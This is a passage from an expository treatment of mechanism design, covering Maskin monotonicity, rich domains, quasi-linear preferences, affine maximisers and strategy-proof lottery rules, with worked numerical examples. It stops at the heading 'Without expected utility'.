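All of these results assume that utility is valuation plus money, but the first step of the method does not need this assumption. Suppose an agent's outcome is a list of quantities, money among them, and u is any smooth utility function for the agent's ordering. If truth-telling is optimal and the rule g is smooth, then

$$\nabla u\big(g(\theta)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}(\theta)=0,$$

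where u represents the ordering of type θ. A small change in the report can therefore move the outcome only along the agent's indifference surface. Replacing u with an increasing transformation multiplies the gradient by a positive number and leaves the equation unchanged, so the condition uses only the agent's ordering. What quasi-linearity adds is that the slope of the payment does not depend on the payment itself, which is why one can find the payment by simple integration.

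Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein (1981), in *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points*, used derivatives to study economies with public and private goods without assuming quasi-linearity. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, summarise their result for the case where all goods are public as essentially that a smooth strategy-proof mechanism must be dictatorial. The result requires that the domain contain, along with any list of preferences, all lists sufficiently close to it, and that the mechanism meet some regularity conditions.

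The three neighbours illustrate how strong smoothness is here. Suppose they cannot use money, and their preferences depend only on the distance between the level and their favourite. The first-order condition becomes

$$(d-\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial\theta_i}=0,$$

so each neighbour either has no marginal influence or gets exactly their favourite level. Where a neighbour has some influence, they also have it at all nearby reports, because the derivative is continuous, and so the level must move one for one with their report. The derivative can therefore only be 0 or 1, and since it cannot jump, it is 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. The rule is either constant or dictatorial. The median is strategy-proof and neither of these, but it has kinks at the points where one neighbour stops being the median and another takes over. Border and Jordan made this observation about smooth rules,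 and for that reason avoided imposing smoothness in their own characterisation.

With private goods, Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein obtain a *serial dictatorship*, in which agents choose in turn from what earlier agents leave. For this they assume that the mechanism is not *bossy*, meaning that no agent can change what another receives without changing their own allocation. The mechanism in which the third consumer's report decides which of the other two gets everything is bossy. So is an auction where the winner pays the highest losing bid, because a losing bidder can raise the winner's price while still getting nothing.

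## Rich domains, and why quasi-linear preferences fall outside them

IPM applies to every domain, but it does little more than restate strategy-proofness. Maskin monotonicity is a more informative ordinal condition, because it lets one infer from a single outcome what a rule must do at many other reports. It is equivalent to strategy-proofness on many of the domains that voting theorists study, but not on the quasi-linear domains that Rochet's theorem and Laffont and Maskin's equations assume. With quasi-linear preferences, strategy-proof rules can violate it and manipulable rules can satisfy it.

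### Maskin monotonicity

Eric Maskin introduced the condition in 1977 to study Nash implementation. In that setting the agents know one another's preferences but the designer does not, and the designer looks for a game whose Nash equilibria all lead to the right outcome. (In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's action is best given what the others actually do.) A rule g that picks one outcome for each list of orderings is *Maskin monotonic* if, for all lists R and R′,

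$$\text{if } g(R)=a \text{ and } (a\,R_i\,b \Rightarrow a\,R_i'\,b \text{ for all } i \text{ and } b),\ \text{ then } g(R')=a.$$

A chosen outcome stays chosen if it does not fall relative to any other outcome in any agent's ordering. Maskin proved that every Nash-implementable rule has this property. With three or more agents, the property is also sufficient for Nash implementation if the rule picks any outcome that all agents but one rank at the top.

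IPM compares the chosen outcome a with one other outcome b and implies only that the rule does not switch to b. Maskin monotonicity applies only when a does not fall relative to any other outcome in the agent's ranking, but then it implies that the rule still picks a.

Some familiar voting rules fail the test. Suppose five people rank three candidates, who get 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Three people rank them x, z, y, and the other two rank them y, z, x. Then x wins with 6 points, against 5 for z and 4 for y. If the first three people move y above z, x is still their favourite and has not fallen relative to any other candidate, but y wins by 7 points to 6.

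### Strict orderings

Dasgupta and colleagues show that IPM implies Maskin monotonicity if every ordering in the domain is strict. Suppose g(R) = a, and agent i's ordering changes to an R_i′ in which a does not fall relative to any other alternative. If the new outcome were some c other than a, agent i could have obtained c by reporting R_i′, so strategy-proofness and strictness would give a P_i c. Because a has not fallen, a P_i′ c. But then an agent with the ordering R_i′ would gain by reporting R_i to get a, which contradicts strategy-proofness. So the outcome is still a, and changing the agents' orderings one at a time proves the general case.

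The argument fails when voters can be indifferent. Suppose three voters elect b if at least two of them strictly prefer it to a, and elect a otherwise. No voter can gain by lying. If all three prefer b and then become indifferent, they all still rank b at least as high as a, but the rule switches to a.

When people care only about what they themselves receive and pay, such indifference is unavoidable. In an auction where the winner pays the highest losing bid, suppose the highest loser's valuation drops from 60 to 55. The loser still receives and pays nothing, and that outcome does not fall relative to any other in the loser's ordering, yet the winner now pays 55 instead of 60. So this auction is strategy-proof but not Maskin monotonic. Klaus and Bochet (2011), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, therefore use a weaker condition for private goods. It requires only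 that the agent whose ordering changed keeps the same individual outcome, which the auction satisfies in this case.

### Rich domains

For the converse, the domain must contain enough orderings. Dasgupta and colleagues call a set of orderings *rich* if the following holds for all R and R′ in the set and all outcomes a and b. Whenever

$$(a\,R\,b\Rightarrow a\,R'\,b)\quad\text{and}\quad(a\,P\,b\Rightarrow a\,P'\,b),$$

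the set also contains an ordering R″ such that, for every outcome c,

$$(a\,R\,c\Rightarrow a\,R''\,c)\quad\text{and}\quad(b\,R'\,c\Rightarrow b\,R''\,c).$$

Suppose type R gets a and type R′ gets b. The first line holds exactly when at least one type strictly prefers the other's outcome, or both are indifferent. The second line means that a does not fall relative to any outcome when R changes to R″, and b does not fall relative to any outcome when R′ changes to R″.

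A Maskin monotonic rule on a rich domain is strategy-proof. Suppose an agent of type R gets a but could get the better outcome b by reporting R′. By richness, there is a type R″ to which monotonicity applies from both R and R′. The rule must then pick a at R″ because it picks a at R, and must also pick b at R″ because it picks b at R′, which is a contradiction.

The set of all orderings is rich, and so is the set of single-peaked orderings. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove richness for the orderings of consumers who always want more of every good and prefer mixtures to extremes. If u and u′ represent two such orderings that both rank a above b, one can rescale them to agree at both a and b. The smaller of the two utilities at each point then represents a suitable R″.

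Bochet and Klaus (2007), in *A Note on Dasgupta, Hammond, and Maskin's (1979) Domain Richness Condition*, reported a domain that was rich by the 1979 definition and a monotonic rule on it that was not strategy-proof. They preferred the version that Maskin and Tomas Sjöström gave in 2002. The proof above works if an implication in the 1979 definition counts as true whenever its first half is false. If the definition is applied only to pairs with a R b, it does not cover two types who each prefer the other's outcome, and the theorem fails. Suppose the only possible orderings are d, b, a, c and its reverse c, a, b, d, and the rule gives a to the first type and b to the second. Each type prefers the other's outcome, yet the rule is monotonic, because a falls relative to c when the ordering changes from the first to the second, and b falls relative to d when it changes back. Dasgupta and colleagues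 probably intended the definition to cover such pairs, since their proof for consumers does.

If a domain is rich and its orderings are strict, then under any strategy-proof rule no group can misreport together in a way that benefits every member. Groves mechanisms do not guarantee this.

### The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem and its relatives

Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that a voting rule on the domain of all strict orderings is Maskin monotonic if and only if it is strategy-proof. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategy-proof rules on this domain with at least three possible outcomes are dictatorships.

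Klaus and Bochet check each direction of this equivalence separately on various domains. Their results for rules that pick one outcome for everybody include the following.

| Possible orderings | Does monotonicity imply strategy-proofness? | Does strategy-proofness imply monotonicity? |
|---|---|---|
| All strict orderings | Yes | Yes |
| Strict single-peaked | Yes | Yes |
| Single-peaked, indifference allowed | Yes | No |
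| Single-peaked and symmetric | No | Yes |

An office thermostat shows how the implications fail. Suppose a rule chooses whichever of 19 and 23 degrees one person prefers. If that person is indifferent, it picks 19 when their favourite temperature is below 21 and 23 otherwise. The rule is strategy-proof. But if the person's favourite changes from 20 to 22 while they remain indifferent between 19 and 23, the outcome changes from 19 to 23, even though both orderings rank the same temperatures above and below 19.

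Now suppose the person's ordering is symmetric, meaning that they always prefer the temperature closer to their favourite. The rule gives them their favourite if it is at most 19, and 23 otherwise. Someone who wants 20 gets 23 and would do better to ask for 19, but the rule is still monotonic. With symmetric orderings, a change of favourite that doesn't lower 23 relative to any other temperature must move the favourite closer to 23 from the same side, and the rule then still picks 23. If asymmetric orderings are also possible, the favourite can move from 20 to 19 without lowering 23 relative to any other temperature. The rule then picks 19 instead of 23, so it is not monotonic.

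Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, allow voters to have an interval of equally good favourites. Monotonicity still implies strategy-proofness in this setting, but only because every monotonic rule is constant.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno divide Maskin monotonicity into two simpler requirements. Their *monotonicity* requires the chosen outcome to stay chosen if someone moves it up their ranking and changes nothing else. *Reshuffling invariance* requires it to stay chosen if the same outcomes remain above it and below it, in whatever order. Every strategy-proof rule satisfies both when people have strict preferences over what they receive. Together, the two requirements are sufficient for strategy-proofness on domains that Barberà, Berga and Moreno call *intertwined*.

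A domain of strict orderings is intertwined if, for any two orderings R and R′ in it and any outcomes x and z with z ranked above x in R, some ordering R″ can be reached from both R and R′. Each step from R to R″ must raise x or reshuffle the outcomes around it, each step from R′ to R″ must do the same for z, and every ordering along the way must belong to the domain. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019) explain in *Arrow on domain conditions* that the equivalence is useful because strategy-proofness may be hard to check directly, while both conditions are easy to check.

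For example, suppose someone with the ordering w, z, x, y gets house x, but would get z by reporting x, y, z, w. Reshuffling the houses above x in the true ordering gives z, w, x, y, and then raising x gives z, x, w, y. The rule must still assign x. Raising z in the false report gives z, x, y, w, and then reshuffling the houses below z also gives z, x, w, y. The rule must assign z here, which is a contradiction. *Two necessary conditions for strategy-proofness* shows that simple models of house allocation and single-peaked domains are intertwined.

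### The indifference-curve argument

The ordinal conditions do not carry over in the same way to quasi-linear preferences. Dasgupta and colleagues noticed that the smaller of two rescaled quasi-linear utilities need not be quasi-linear. That left open whether another construction would supply R″, and Laffont and Maskin proved in their 1982 paper that none does.

With the amount of a good on the horizontal axis and the agent's money on the vertical axis, a type's quasi-linear indifference curves are vertical shifts of one another, so the vertical distance between any two is the same at every amount of the good. Suppose types R_1 and R_2 both prefer a to b. Let d_1 and d_2 be the vertical distances between their respective indifference curves through a and b, and suppose d_1 > d_2. If the domain were rich, it would contain an R_3 such that a does not fall relative to any alternative when R_1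 changes to R_3, and b does not fall relative to any alternative when R_2 changes to R_3.

1. Every outcome on R_1's curve through a is exactly as good as a for R_1, so it is no better than a for R_3. Therefore R_3's curve through a lies on or above R_1's.

2. Look at the amount of the good in b. The curves of both R_1 and R_3 through b pass through the same point there, and R_3's curve through a is at least as high as R_1's. So the distance between R_3's two curves is at least d_1.

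3. By the same reasoning, R_3's curve through b lies on or above R_2's. At the amount of the good in a, this makes the distance between R_3's two curves at most d_2.

4. If R_3 is quasi-linear, the distance is the same at both amounts. It cannot be at least d_1 and at most d_2, because d_1 is larger.

For instance, let a be "the painting for 10" and b be "no painting and no payment". A first buyer, who values the painting at 40, prefers a to b by 30, and a second, who values it at 20, prefers a to b by 10. The first buyer is indifferent between a and receiving 30 without the painting, so the painting must be worth at least 40 under R_3. The second buyer is indifferent between b and the painting for 20, so the painting must be worth at most 20 under R_3.

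A buyer whose willingness to pay varies with how much money she has can meet both requirements. Suppose she has 30 in cash and ranks outcomes by the money she has left, counted triple if she owns the painting. Buying the painting for 10 leaves her with 20, which counts as 60, the same as receiving 30 without the painting. Buying it for 20 leaves her with 10, which counts as 30, the same as buying nothing.

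The following rule shows the effect of leaving out the buyer with 30 in cash. A seller offers the painting for 10, but only to buyers who report a valuation of at least 30. If all buyers are quasi-linear, the rule is Maskin monotonic, because the painting for 10 falls in a buyer's ranking if the valuation drops, and buying nothing falls if the valuation rises. But the rule is not strategy-proof, since a buyer with a valuation of 20 will claim to value the painting at 30. Once the domain includes the buyer with 30 in cash, no extension of the rule is monotonic, because monotonicity would require her to get the painting for 10 and also to get nothing.

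In 1979 Dasgupta and colleagues thought that most domains of economic interest were probably rich. Laffont and Maskin replied, in effect, that the domain of quasi-linear preferences, the family economists used most in work on public goods, was not rich. They also showed that the domain of Cobb–Douglas preferences over two goods, under which consumers spend a fixed share of their budget on each, is not rich.

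### Nash equilibrium and dominant strategies

On a rich domain, every Nash-implementable rule that selects a single outcome for each list of preferences is Maskin monotonic and therefore strategy-proof. Requiring only Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies thus doesn't let a designer implement any additional rules of this kind. In particular, the dictatorship result for unrestricted orderings extends to Nash implementation.

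Laffont and Maskin's 1982 paper studies what happens for quasi-linear preferences. A community chooses a level K of a public good between 0 and 1, and each person's valuation v_i can be any strictly concave, differentiable function with its peak strictly between 0 and 1. They assume that the decision varies continuously with the valuations, that people with identical valuations get their common favourite, and that shifting every valuation along the scale shifts the decision by the same amount. (A technical condition deals with ties.) For both kinds of implementation, the possible decision rules are then those for which K solves

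$$h\big(v_1'(K),\dots,v_n'(K)\big)=0.$$

Here v_i′(K) is person i's marginal valuation at K, and h is a continuous function that is zero when all its arguments are zero and rises when they all rise. K is the efficient level if h is the sum of the marginal valuations, the lowest favourite level if h is their minimum, and the median favourite level if h is their median.

The transfers differ. Under Nash implementation, i's transfer can be any function of K and everybody's marginal valuations at K. Strategy-proofness requires

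$$t_i=-\int_0^K h_i\big(v_{-i}'(s)\big)\,ds+H_i(v_{-i}),$$

where h_i is the marginal valuation that person i would need for the level s to solve the equation, given the others' marginal valuations. (Where no such number exists, h_i is zero.) When h is the sum, h_i is minus the others' total marginal valuation, and the formula gives the Groves transfers.

Nash implementation and strategy-proofness each allow transfers that the other rules out. Suppose the community chooses the efficient level K and nobody pays anything. If someone's valuation changes without this outcome falling relative to any alternative in their ranking, their marginal valuation at K must stay the same, so K remains efficient. The rule is therefore Maskin monotonic and, with three or more people, Nash-implementable. But it is not strategy-proof, as in the earlier example of the neighbour who wanted 9 hours of street lighting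 and reported 18. Groves transfers make the rule strategy-proof but not Maskin monotonic, because they depend on the others' valuations over a whole range of levels, and these can change while every marginal valuation at K stays the same. A median rule without transfers is both strategy-proof and Maskin monotonic.

The difference affects whether the budget can balance. Under Nash implementation, any of these decision rules can be used with zero transfers. Laffont and Maskin prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a strategy-proof rule that treats people alike balances the budget only if the community always picks the k-th lowest favourite level for some fixed k. The three neighbours could balance the budget with an efficient mechanism only because their valuations came from a small quadratic family.

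### Dictators and affine maximisers

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows what strategy-proofness permits when any ordering is possible. Kevin Roberts proved the corresponding theorem for quasi-linear preferences in 1979. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, at least three of them, and each agent may place any money value on each outcome. Suppose also that the allocation rule picks every outcome for some reports. If the rule is implementable, there are weights k_i ≥ 0, not all zero, and constants C(x) such that the rule always picks an outcome x that maximises

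$$\sum_i k_i\,v_i(x)+C(x).$$

Such a rule is an *affine maximiser*. Conversely, suitable payments exist for every affine maximiser whose weights are all positive.

Suppose two districts choose among a park, a library and a pool. District 1 has a weight of 2, district 2 has a weight of 1, and the library gets a bonus of 3.

| | Park | Library | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to district 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
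| Value to district 2 | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Weighted total with bonus | 20 | 23 | 20 |
| Price for district 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Price for district 2 | 0 | 9 | 20 |

The library wins. District 1's price for an option is the difference between the best total without district 1, which is 20 for the pool, and that option's total without district 1, divided by district 1's weight. Its price for the library is (20 − 15)/2 = 2.5. District 1's prices depend only on district 2's report, and the library is its best option at these prices, worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The library is also best for district 2, worth 12 − 9 = 3. Without the weights and the bonus, the pool would win with a total value of 20.

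A dictatorship is the special case in which only one agent has a positive weight and the constants are equal. Money allows many more rules because a menu can offer an outcome at a higher or lower price. In the voting proof, the rule could only include an outcome or leave it out, so one voter's menu had to contain either a single outcome or all of them. Here, district 2 can influence the decision without controlling it. If its value for the pool rises from 20 to 30, district 1's prices for the park and the library each rise by 5, and the pool becomes district 1's best option.

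This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people can have any ordering over the final outcomes. When those outcomes include payments, quasi-linearity excludes most orderings. For example, nobody can prefer to pay more or care what others pay.

Roberts's theorem needs unrestricted valuations. With one object and two bidders who care only about winning it, a seller could give it to bidder 1 whenever the square of bidder 1's value exceeds bidder 2's value. If the values are 5 and 16, bidder 1 wins and pays 4, the value whose square equals bidder 2's value. This rule is implementable but is not an affine maximiser. In Laffont and Maskin's rules, h can likewise be the sum of the cube of one person's marginal valuation and the other person's marginal valuation. Cycle monotonicity also covers these cases.

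Maskin monotonicity is a good substitute for strategy-proofness in voting but is misleading in auctions. It permits a seller to refuse buyers who are willing to pay the price, and it rules out the second-price auction. IPM and menus classify both mechanisms correctly.

Ordinal characterisations can still work in problems with money. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020) designed a different richness property for such problems. On domains that have it, a mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if it satisfies a simple monotonicity condition and a posted-price property. Their results cover auctions of one or several objects and the provision of public goods.

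## Whether utility numbers add information that orderings lack

Whether utility numbers add information that orderings lack depends on whether the numbers are valuations or expected utilities. The question arises because affine maximisers add up what an outcome is worth to different agents and Rochet's cycle monotonicity adds up what different types would gain by misreporting, while an ordering has no numbers to add. A valuation is an amount of money, and anyone who knows how an agent ranks pairs of outcome and payment can work it out. An expected utility describes how an agent ranks gambles, and the agent's ranking of sure outcomes does not determine it.

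### Valuations come from the ordering

A quasi-linear agent is indifferent between (x, p) and (y, q) exactly when

$$v(y)-v(x)=q-p.$$

Two payments that make the agent indifferent are therefore enough to determine the difference between two valuations. In the example of three goods that no prices can support, type 1 values a at 2 and b at 3, so it is indifferent between getting a for free and paying 1 for b.

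The gain Δ(θ, θ′) in Rochet's condition is the largest surcharge that type θ would pay to get the outcome of θ′ instead of its own. In the example, each type would pay 1 more for the next type's good, so the sum of 3 that violates cycle monotonicity is determined entirely by the types' orderings over goods and payments.

Adding a constant to a type's valuation does not change its ordering, its surcharges or any cycle sum. For example, type 1 could value the goods at 102, 103 and 100 instead of 2, 3 and 0. The convention that v(nothing) = 0 selects one of these equivalent valuations.

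Money fixes the scale of each type's utility. Suppose a type that values an object at 70 gets it, and a type that values it at 50 does not. If they exchanged outcomes, their gains would sum to 50 − 70 = −20. Now represent the second type by 2(v − p), which leaves its ordering unchanged. Its gain becomes 100, and the sum becomes 30. But payments now also count double for this type, so they no longer cancel when we add the incentive constraints around the cycle. They cancel only if one unit of money lowers every type's utility by one unit, which fixes the scale.

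Cycle monotonicity uses a particular utility representation, but no information about intensity of preference beyond willingness to pay. A billionaire and a pensioner who would each pay at most 50 for a concert ticket have the same valuation, although 50 matters much more to the pensioner.

The ordering must include payments, because a ranking of the goods alone is not enough. A type that values a, b and c at 2, 3 and 0 and a type that values them at 1, 9 and 0 both rank b first, a second and c third, but the first would pay up to 1 to get b instead of a, and the second up to 8.

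Even an ordering that includes payments doesn't determine how someone ranks gambles. Suppose two buyers value a painting at 50, one with utility v − p and the other with utility (v − p)³. They rank all certain pairs of outcome and payment in the same order. A seller offers each buyer a choice between the painting for 20 and a coin toss that gives them the painting free on heads and nothing on tails. The first buyer compares 30 with an expected 25 and buys the painting. The second compares 27,000 with an expected 62,500 and takes the coin toss.

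### Choosing between lotteries

Many rules without money use chance, for instance to break ties between pupils who want the same school place. An agent then has to compare lotteries over outcomes. In expected utility theory, the agent assigns a utility u(x) to each outcome x and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of these numbers. Two utility functions rank all lotteries alike exactly when one equals α times the other plus β, for some α > 0 and some β.

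For an agent who ranks a first, b second and c third, we can therefore set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. The only remaining number is x = u(b), which lies between 0 and 1. The agent is indifferent between b for certain and a lottery that gives a with probability x and c otherwise. Like a valuation, x marks a point of indifference, but in probability instead of money.

Now let this agent choose between b for certain and an even chance of a or c. Option b has utility x and the lottery has expected utility ½, so the agent gets b if x is at least ½ and the lottery otherwise. The rule is strategy-proof because the agent always receives a best option from a fixed menu.

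An agent with x = 0.6 gets b and an agent with x = 0.4 gets the lottery, although both rank the sure outcomes in the order a, b, c. A rule that uses only this ranking must treat the two agents alike, so it cannot reproduce these assignments. If it gives both agents b, the second loses 0.1 in expected utility, and if it gives both the lottery, the first loses 0.1.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that strategy-proof rules can hardly use utility numbers. That argument concerned two representations of the same ordering over the rule's outcomes. Here the outcomes are lotteries, and the two agents order them differently. IPM and the menu characterisation still hold if the orderings are over lotteries.

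A designer who cares only about rankings may still want agents to choose between lotteries. Carroll (2018) shows this in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences* with a single agent who has one of three possible rankings.

| Ranking | Lotteries that the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| a, d, b, c | Even chance of a or d |
| b, c, a, d | Even chance of b or c |
| a, b, c, d | Either of the two |

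The planner can achieve this goal by offering both lotteries and letting the agent choose. But a rule that asks only for the ranking must assign one of the lotteries to the third type. An agent of this type with utilities of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for a, b, c and d prefers the even chance of b or c. One with utilities of 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 prefers the even chance of a or d. Whichever lottery the rule assigns, some agents with this ranking will report a different one.

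### Strategy-proofness by stochastic dominance

The ordinal approach can still handle lotteries if it uses a stricter definition of strategy-proofness. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn strict rankings into probabilities of winning. He called such a rule strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever utility function fits the voter's ranking.

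This condition needs no utility functions. Suppose the voter ranks the alternatives y_1, …, y_m, and let P_k be the probability that one of the top k wins. The voter's expected utility is

$$u(y_m)+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\big[u(y_k)-u(y_{k+1})\big]P_k.$$

The gaps in the square brackets can be any positive numbers. So one lottery is at least as good as another for every utility function that fits the ranking if and only if each of its P_k is at least as high. This relation is *first-order stochastic dominance*. A rule that uses only rankings is strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense when the lottery a voter gets by reporting truthfully dominates every lottery the voter could get by lying.

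In the example with a, b and c, the even chance of a or c gives a higher probability of getting a (½ instead of 0), while b for certain gives a higher probability of getting a or b (1 instead of ½), so neither dominates the other. A rule that uses only rankings is therefore manipulable if an agent with the ranking a, b, c has both on the menu. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if, for every possible ranking, the menu contains one lottery that dominates all the others.

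The requirement is restrictive in voting. Gibbard proved that, on the domain of all strict rankings, every strategy-proof rule is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. A *unilateral* rule uses only one ballot, and a *duple* rule can elect only two alternatives, fixed in advance. For instance, one can draw a ballot at random and elect its top-ranked alternative, or draw two alternatives at random and hold a majority vote between them.

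With three alternatives, the random pair leaves out a unanimous favourite a third of the time. We can rule this out by requiring that an alternative never win if everyone ranks some other alternative above it. Gibbard, who credits the result to Hugo Sonnenschein, shows that only lotteries over dictators then remain if there are at least three alternatives.

Even these can be wasteful. Suppose one voter has utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 for a, b and c, and another has utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing one of their ballots at random and choosing its top option gives each an expected utility of 0.5, but both would get 0.9 from b. Gibbard proved that a strategy-proof rule must be an ordinary dictatorship if it never chooses a lottery when another would be better for everyone. He called mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

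Letting voters report more than an ordering does not remove the difficulty. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), Gibbard allowed any finite set of strategies and required only that every voter have a dominant strategy for every utility function. Again, only mixtures of unilateral and duple rules qualify. *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) gives a new proof of Aanund Hylland's theorem that, when voters report full utility functions, any strategy-proof rule that meets a weak unanimity condition is a random dictatorship, which uses only each voter's favourite.

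Without unanimity, utility functions do allow more strategy-proof rules than orderings. Barberà, Bogomolnaia and van der Stel (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Rules for Expected Utility Maximizers*, describe unilateral rules in which one agent chooses from any fixed set of lotteries, as in the example with x. Their duple rules mix two fixed lotteries in proportions that depend on which agents prefer which lottery.

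Strategy-proofness also rules out less when the domain is restricted. Roy and Sadhukhan (2020) recall in *On the equivalence of strategy-proofness and upper contour strategy-proofness* that when preferences are single-peaked, the unanimous strategy-proof rules are mixtures of min-max rules, a family that includes the median.

Using preference intensities can raise welfare even with two alternatives if truth-telling only has to be optimal on average over the others' reports. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (2025) gives examples with three or more voters in which a rule that uses intensities and treats voters alike achieves higher welfare than any ordinal rule. This is impossible if truth-telling must be a dominant strategy, because a voter who prefers a to b wants a to be as likely as possible, however strong the preference. For given reports by the others, the rule must therefore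 respond in the same way to a weak preference and a strong one.

### Continuity and ordinality

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, study when rules that may use utility functions freely end up depending only on the rankings. There are finitely many alternatives, and the domain can be any set of strict rankings, together with all positive utility functions that represent them. As before, we fix the other agents' reports and write f(v) for the lottery an agent gets by reporting the utility function v.

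Ehlers and colleagues define two notions of ordinality:

- A rule is *vNM-ordinal* (after von Neumann and Morgenstern) if f(v) = f(αv + β) for all α > 0 and all β. It may use the agent's ranking of lotteries, but not the scale of the utilities.
- A rule is *strongly ordinal* if f(v) = f(v′) whenever v and v′ rank the sure alternatives alike.

The choice between b and the even chance is not strongly ordinal. It is vNM-ordinal if tie-breaking depends only on x, but strategy-proofness does not guarantee that it does. At x = ½ the agent is indifferent, so a strategy-proof rule could give b to an agent with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and the lottery to an agent with utilities 1, ½ and 0. Ehlers and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that a strategy-proof rule may depend on the scale of the utilities.

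Their first theorem is that every strategy-proof rule is vNM-ordinal except on a set of utility functions of measure zero. As in Rochet's linear case, the proof starts from the convex function U(v) = v · f(v), the utility from telling the truth. Wherever U has a gradient, that gradient is f(v). The incentive constraints imply that U(αv + β) = αU(v) + β, so U has the same gradient at v and at αv + β. Exceptions can therefore occur only where U has no gradient, and a convex function has a gradient almost everywhere.

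The exceptions disappear if the rule is *cone continuous*, meaning that the lottery varies continuously with the utilities as long as the ranking stays the same. The second theorem is that every cone continuous, strategy-proof rule is vNM-ordinal. This rules out some attractive rules, such as one under which each alternative wins with a probability proportional to the sum of its utilities. That rule is cone continuous, but a voter can change the outcome by doubling all their reported utilities, so it is not strategy-proof. If two voters have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c, each alternative wins with probability 1/3. By reporting 4, 2 and 0, the first voter raises the probability of a to 4/9 and gains 2/9 in expected utility.

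By the third theorem, every strategy-proof rule that is *uniformly* cone continuous is strongly ordinal. Uniform cone continuity means that reports within a certain distance of each other lead to similar lotteries, where the distance is the same for all utility functions with a given ranking. To prove the theorem, let v and v′ be two utility functions with the same ranking. By the second theorem, f(v) = f(εv) and f(v′) = f(εv′) for every ε > 0. As ε shrinks, εv and εv′ become arbitrarily close, so uniform continuity makes the difference between f(εv) and f(εv′) arbitrarily small. But this difference does not depend on ε, so it must be zero.

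Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two theorems with a menu that contains a continuum of lotteries. An agent who reports x gets

$$a \text{ with probability } \tfrac12-\tfrac{x^2}{4},\quad b \text{ with probability } \tfrac{x}{2},\quad c \text{ with probability } \tfrac12-\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac{x^2}{4}.$$

An agent of type x who reports r loses (x − r)²/4, so the rule is strategy-proof. With x = 0.4 the probabilities are 0.46, 0.20 and 0.34, and with x = 0.6 they are 0.41, 0.30 and 0.29. The lottery varies continuously and depends only on x, so the rule is cone continuous and vNM-ordinal, as the second theorem requires. It is not strongly ordinal, so by the third theorem it cannot be uniformly continuous. The utilities (ε, 0.4ε, 0) and (ε, 0.6ε, 0) are only 0.2ε apart, yet they lead to these two different lotteries however small ε is.

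The continuity here comes from the curvature of the menu. If the menu were instead the straight line of all mixtures of b and the even chance, the agent would choose one end when x is below ½ and the other end when x is above ½, so the outcome would still jump. This is a counterexample to a suggestion in the same team's 2014 draft, *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal*, that choosing the best lottery from any compact convex set gives a cone continuous rule.

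### Is continuity a reasonable requirement?

Ehlers and colleagues defend continuity by arguing that small changes in people's reports should not change the outcome dramatically. They add that strategy-proofness already implies continuity almost everywhere, so cone continuity strengthens it only slightly.

But this small strengthening excludes many rules. If a rule is cone continuous and has only finitely many possible lotteries, it is constant for each ranking, whether or not it is strategy-proof, because the lottery cannot change gradually between items on a finite list. Cone continuity thus excludes the choice between b and the even chance only because the agent has just two options. An agent with x close to ½ hardly cares which option the rule selects, though other people affected by the outcome may.

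Uniform continuity is harder to defend. Carroll calls it a strong requirement and points out that if it applied across all rankings rather than within each one, the rule would have to be constant. Whether a rule satisfies it depends on how we measure distance between utility functions. If every agent reports utilities scaled to 1, x and 0, the rule with the continuum of lotteries is uniformly continuous, since a small change in x never changes the probabilities much. The third theorem therefore relies on differences in scale, even though a continuous strategy-proof rule must ignore them by the second theorem.

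Scale is meaningful in some of the applications that Ehlers and colleagues describe, such as managers who choose among production plans and know their own profits from each. Suppose one manager's profits from a, b and c are 1, 0.4 and 0 cents. Under the rule with the continuum of lotteries, if the manager overstates the profit from b by a fifth of a cent, the probability of b rises from 20% to 30%. The manager loses only a hundredth of a cent, but colleagues with more at stake could lose a great deal. But the objection stands if utilities only describe rankings of lotteries.

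Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, avoid the problem by requiring continuity only for scaled utilities and only within each ranking, and they do not require it to be uniform. In their model, three agents each receive one of three objects by lottery. A rule that meets this continuity condition and is strategy-proof, efficient and non-bossy must be strongly ordinal. Whether this holds for more than three agents is an open question.

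Carroll justifies ordinal rules without any continuity assumption. In his model, the planner's goal depends only on rankings, and agents may be unsure of their own preferences over lotteries, so other people's information could affect those preferences. With at least two agents, strict rankings and a technical condition on the goal, he proves that if the planner can achieve the goal whatever form this dependence takes, a rule that asks only for rankings can achieve it too. Letting one agent choose between lotteries no longer works in general, because others could lie to influence the choice. The result does not cover a planner who cares about intensities, such as one who wants to maximise total utility.

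### Without expected utility

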